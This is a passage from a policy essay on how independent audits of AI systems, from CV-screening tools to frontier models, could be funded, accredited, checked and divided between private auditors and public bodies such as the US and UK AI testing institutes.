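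Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on a single client. In accounting, the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would exceed either threshold, because at least one of the five would supply 20% or more of its fees. They accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that firms may have to earn money from other work.

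Most current proposals let developers choose their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. Its examples include the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors, and a Connecticut pilot. In the pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five auditors whose certificates would help a company in court.

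Companies may resist losing the choice of reviewer. After the 2008 financial crisis, US policymakers considered a federal board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new security, so that sellers could no longer shop for a good rating. Firms in the market "flatly rejected" the idea, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Stakeholders Oppose Scheme to Set Up a Federal Board*. The Securities and Exchange Commission studied the proposal but never created the board.

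A voluntary fund is easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common pool. An independent manager would run it, partly because pooling money among competitors can conflict with antitrust law. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But the companies could stop paying if they disliked the results.

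Even an auditor paid from a pool may have other reasons to please the company, such as a consulting contract. Vehicle testers in New York had a similar motive, because many garages also sold repairs. *Auditing with Accountability*, a study of the accounting profession, argues that consulting and auditing require incompatible cultures, so combining them leaves auditors less free to be sceptical. It adds that more competition probably would not solve the problem, because audits also failed when there were five or even eight large firms.

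Banning auditors from all consulting would exclude many firms that know AI well. A narrower rule could let a firm advise one company and audit another. That would work for CV tools, but a firm that advised four of the five leading frontier developers could audit only the fifth.

Ties can also form after an auditor is chosen. The US government's testing centre picked Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. A regulator therefore needs to check an auditor's independence before every audit, as Britain's financial regulator does with its skilled persons.

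### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these safeguards in one institution. The federation is a US non-profit that works on science policy. Its September memo, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, asks Congress to create a federal clearinghouse with four functions:

1. It would oversee the firms that audit AI.
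2. It would accredit them against minimum standards.
3. It would finance audits through a fee that AI companies opt into, so that new audit firms could enter the market.
4. It would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an auditor to each audit.

A developer that wanted an audit before releasing a model would pay the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would then choose and pay an accredited firm with no ties to the developer. If the firm wrote a harsh report, the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient firm the next year. New audit firms also wouldn't have to win over developers to get work, which could increase the supply of auditors.

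In the earlier formula for an auditor's incentives, the clearinghouse reduces *G*, the gain from leniency. It could also raise *L*, what a lenient auditor stands to lose, because a firm that lost its accreditation would lose every client in the scheme. But *p*, the chance of getting caught, would stay low unless the clearinghouse also repeated some of the auditors' work.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. The companies that join pay for a system that also improves the reputation of those that don't. Congress could make participation a condition of selling AI to the government, which would attract most large developers but few makers of CV tools.

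Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer government oversight of private auditors to a new independent agency that does the reviews itself, because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence and expertise of such agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure if, for example, a president pressed it to assign the strictest auditor to a company that had criticised the government. Random assignment under published rules would make such interference harder to hide.

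### Accreditation and back-checks

The White House accord of September 2026 illustrates the problem with outside review that lacks accreditation. It asks developers to bring in outside assessors but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open.

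The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds AI-specific rules, such as those on auditors' competence, to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. An accreditation body can use it to reject a certifier whose staff don't understand machine learning.

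Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows only that a body is competent to audit how a company manages AI. A certifier could do that job perfectly without running a single test CV, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company define fairness for itself. TÜV Rheinland was also an officially designated reviewer when it approved PIP's quality system. A regulator that wants CV tools tested has to accredit auditors for that task, ideally by giving them a tool with known defects and counting how many they find.

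Stricter accreditation can also cause a shortage of auditors, as it did for medical devices in the EU. The European think tank interface proposed requiring developers of general-purpose models to get an outside assessment unless they search for four weeks and find no qualified assessor. A developer that wanted the exemption could deter assessors by offering a low fee or an impossible timetable, so the regulator would do better to run the search itself.

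Back-checks test an auditor's results, which accreditation can't do. Rerunning the auditor's test CVs through a CV tool costs much less than a full review. For a frontier model, a second team could repeat some of the tests and inspect the files behind the rest, much as public inspectors do with company audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce the work.

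### Access, publication and liability

A right of access is the only direct remedy when an auditor can't see what matters. Developers reasonably worry about leaks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest addressing this with methods from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. In a merger, a "clean team" can read a competitor's secrets but takes no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful, and an audit firm could separate its staff in the same way.

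An audit has to hide the tests from the developer as well as the model from the auditor, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. Software that does both exists, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

A developer may still refuse to hand over evidence. Accountants who can't get the evidence they need must say so in their audit opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company has no good reason for refusing. Doing so costs almost nothing and removes the advantage of hiding a bad document, as long as the auditor knows the document exists.

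Publishing audits has had mixed results. In New York, employers had to publish their audits, but few did, and there is little sign that the published figures led anyone to correct a biased tool. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report state its scope, what the auditor left out and why, how much assurance it gives and any reservations. An employer could then see that an audit of a CV tool covered sex but not age. The regulator should also get the full version, which Illinois law doesn't explicitly guarantee. Sending an unredacted copy instead of a redacted one takes little extra work, apart from keeping it secure.

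Liability gives auditors a financial reason to be careful even if the regulator never checks, and those who sell certificates may need the threat of a lawsuit. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggested that independent evaluation may depend on exposing auditors to liability while protecting researchers from it. Without that protection, a company that sues a university group for testing its software could end that kind of research.

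Suppose an auditor gains €30,000 from a false pass that causes €2 million of harm, and the victims have a 5% chance of making the auditor pay. The auditor's expected loss is €100,000, which is enough to deter it. But a small firm can't pay €2 million, and insurance might cost more than the firm earns. If the law capped damages at €200,000 to keep small firms in the market, the expected loss would fall to €10,000, a third of the gain. The PIP victims' long wait for compensation suggests 5% may be too high.

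AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead. An insurer that misjudges a model loses its own money, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses. If a model had a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. An insurer that could pay at most $1 billion would expect to lose only $1 million of that, so it would have little reason to care about the other $99 million. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

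### Conditions for a useful assessment

The safeguards so far make auditors more honest, skilled and careful. They do less about vague criteria or an audit that covers the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a poorly constructed system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Each warning implies a condition for a good system:

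- **The audit follows the risk to its source.** If recruiters read only the top 50 CVs, the auditor has to test who reaches the top 50.
- **The people affected help choose the criteria.** Disabled applicants may know that a timed test excludes them, while an auditor who looks only at sex and race would never ask.
- **A pass doesn't excuse the company.** An applicant who suffers discrimination should still be able to sue, even if the tool has a certificate.

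These conditions also cost money, because consultation takes months and a wider scope means more tests. The last condition also gives companies less reason to volunteer, as with California's SB 813.

The centre also notes that current proposals range from audits of simple, single-purpose tools to tests of complex systems with many uses. One set of rules is unlikely to suit both. An auditor can examine the main way people will use a CV tool, but has to choose which of a frontier model's thousands of uses to examine.

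### Assurance levels with a public backstop

Brundage and colleagues propose varying the safeguards with the depth of the audit. Their four levels differ in time, access, who does the work, and what an auditor could still miss. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Cost | Who audits | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
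| 2 | $1 million or more | Accredited auditors, with waiting periods for staff who change sides and limits on dependence on one client | Secret training runs; problems in systems outside the sample |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors over a number of years, with money from someone other than the developer | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
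| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody anticipated |

At Level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and that staff had followed the release procedure. At Level 3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because it would have continuous records of how the company uses its computers.

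Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so the price is not a major obstacle. But the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is also $1 million, so a developer might save nothing by complying. For a CV-software firm with $2 million in revenue, even the cheapest Level 1 audit would cost 15% of revenue, so this design suits only the largest developers.

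The ban on payment by the developer starts only at Level 3, which isn't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Until then, the audits that companies can buy would have weaker protection against leniency than the Gujarat reform gave pollution audits.

Private auditors would do most of the auditing at the lower levels. The government would act as a backstop by setting minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence and ensuring that negligent or misleading audits had consequences. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The PCAOB's recent troubles show that such a body needs secure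 funding.

A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changed significantly. This would prevent a developer from using an old model's audit to advertise a new one. It would also create a lot of work, and experts don't yet agree on how large a change should require another review.

### Dividing the work in three steps

Stein and colleagues offer a method for deciding which reviews a public body should do itself. It starts with judging how critical the review is, based on the sensitivity of the information, the cost of verification, the uncertainty of the risk and the possible harm to outsiders. The more critical the review, the more it needs an auditor who doesn't depend on the company.

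The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, money, expertise and access to do the work. Efficiency matters more when a review is less critical or there are many systems to review. In the third step, the government assigns each part of the review separately. One body may design the test, another collect the evidence and a third judge it.

The table applies this method to three reviews. The ratings are illustrative.

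| | CV-screening tool | Device that detects tumours | Test of a frontier model for weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | Trade secrets, applicants' data | Trade secrets, patient records | Test answers that could help an attacker |
| Cost of verification | Fairly low | High, because it needs clinical evidence | High, because it needs rare experts |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Moderate | Moderate, with established methods | High |
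| Possible harm to outsiders | Lost jobs | Missed or wrong diagnoses | Mass deaths |
| Who designs the test | Public body with auditors | Public body with medical experts | Public body with developers and experts |
| Who collects the evidence | Private auditors | Maker and private reviewers; public staff for new kinds of device | Public body with appointed experts |
| Who judges it | Private auditors, with public back-checks | Private reviewers for familiar devices, public body for new ones | Public body |

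Private auditors are best suited to CV tools, because there are hundreds of tools, many of the tests are cheap to repeat, and a mistake in one review doesn't endanger a whole country. But officials should still decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because that is a political and legal question. They should also keep back-checking the audits, since rejected applicants can't tell when a tool has wrongly passed.

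A patient can die if a tumour detector misses a cancer, so its review needs more public involvement. In the United States, the FDA makes the final decision on new devices, whereas the EU leaves most certificates to notified bodies. Regulators could make good use of scarce officials by having them examine devices that work in a way nobody has assessed before, while private reviewers compare new versions of familiar scanner programs with the old ones. Familiar products should still get some public checks, because the FDA refused nine devices that outside reviewers had recommended.

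The test for weapons knowledge scores high on every condition. An expert might ask the model to help with each step of making a pathogen more dangerous. To judge the replies, the expert has to know the right answers. Brundage and colleagues note that the questions and answer keys can themselves be too dangerous to publish. Some of the knowledge is secret, so a private auditor would need a security clearance. The tester also needs a version of the model without its safeguards, to see what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

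Public bodies already do this kind of work. The American centre, now called CAISSI, had completed more than 40 model assessments when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. But the centre has no statutory authority, The Next Web reports, so a developer can stop cooperating at any time.

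Reserving only the weapons tests for public staff would also greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Stein and colleagues estimated that this kind of expert testing takes 10 to 100 people one month per model. At ten models a year, that is about 8 to 83 full-time staff, compared with 33 to 333 for all four labour-intensive kinds of test. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, which is within the range for weapons tests, but most of them are probably not weapons experts.

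### Should private auditors or officials test frontier models?

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors for most of the work on frontier models. They argue that governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, adapting to new kinds of model and getting sustained access to secret information. They also want to avoid concentrating power in a government that writes the rules, tests the models, punishes the companies and buys their products for its army.

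A dispute in June 2026 illustrates the worry about power. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that there was no neutral way to settle the argument. An independent auditor with access to both sides' evidence could at least have told the public whose account was more accurate.

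Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave most audits of management and security, along with simpler black-box tests, to private firms under public supervision. Officials who test models themselves also gain the experience to recognise a poor private audit.

Expertise is a weaker argument for private auditors than it seems, because audit firms compete with governments for the same few experts. Britain's institute has shown that a government can hire them if it changes its pay rules. The argument about access depends on the law. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses access, whereas a private auditor without legal backing gets only the access its contract allows. Speed is a better argument for private auditors, since a firm can usually hire or subcontract within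 weeks.

Stein and colleagues' method starts from how governments already divide the work, but governments may have copied each other's mistakes. The method also treats public bodies as the most independent option, but while they are the most independent of pressure from companies, they may not be the most independent of pressure from politicians.

The two sides agree more than their emphasis suggests. Brundage and colleagues think purely private auditing would be inadequate, and they expect Level 4 to need government involvement, partly for access to secret information. They also report that tests by the American and British public bodies found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage has an interest in the outcome because he founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to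 The Decoder.

### Public reviewers can lose their independence

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, came under closer White House control in 2026. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

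In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, ABC News reports. The arrangement could help the centre's budget, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. One critic, Siegel Singh, co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal and wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work.

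A new reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result. But the centre no longer publishes its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Without them, outsiders can't compare the centre's findings with those of other testers. The White House also kept its framework for evaluating models secret after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that the government's approach to evaluation fails at its basic task of building public trust.

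A private auditor may go easy on a company that pays it. Public funding protects a reviewer from that pressure but leaves it dependent on whoever controls its budget and its director's job. It may then go easy on a company the president likes, or be unfairly harsh on one the president dislikes.

Making testers more independent of politicians could help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry while keeping a public mission. The centre would be less exposed to political pressure, but not immune, because it would still need a government contract.

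In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modeled on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry would probably fund the new regulator, which raises the problem of companies paying their own examiners again. FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public members' interests can shift over time. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies.

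Congress could give CAISSI some protection without creating a new institution. It could appoint the director for a fixed term, set the budget for several years at a time and require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, with dangerous details removed. A developer could also let the British institute test the same model. If the two bodies disagreed, or only one published its findings, outsiders would know which questions to ask.
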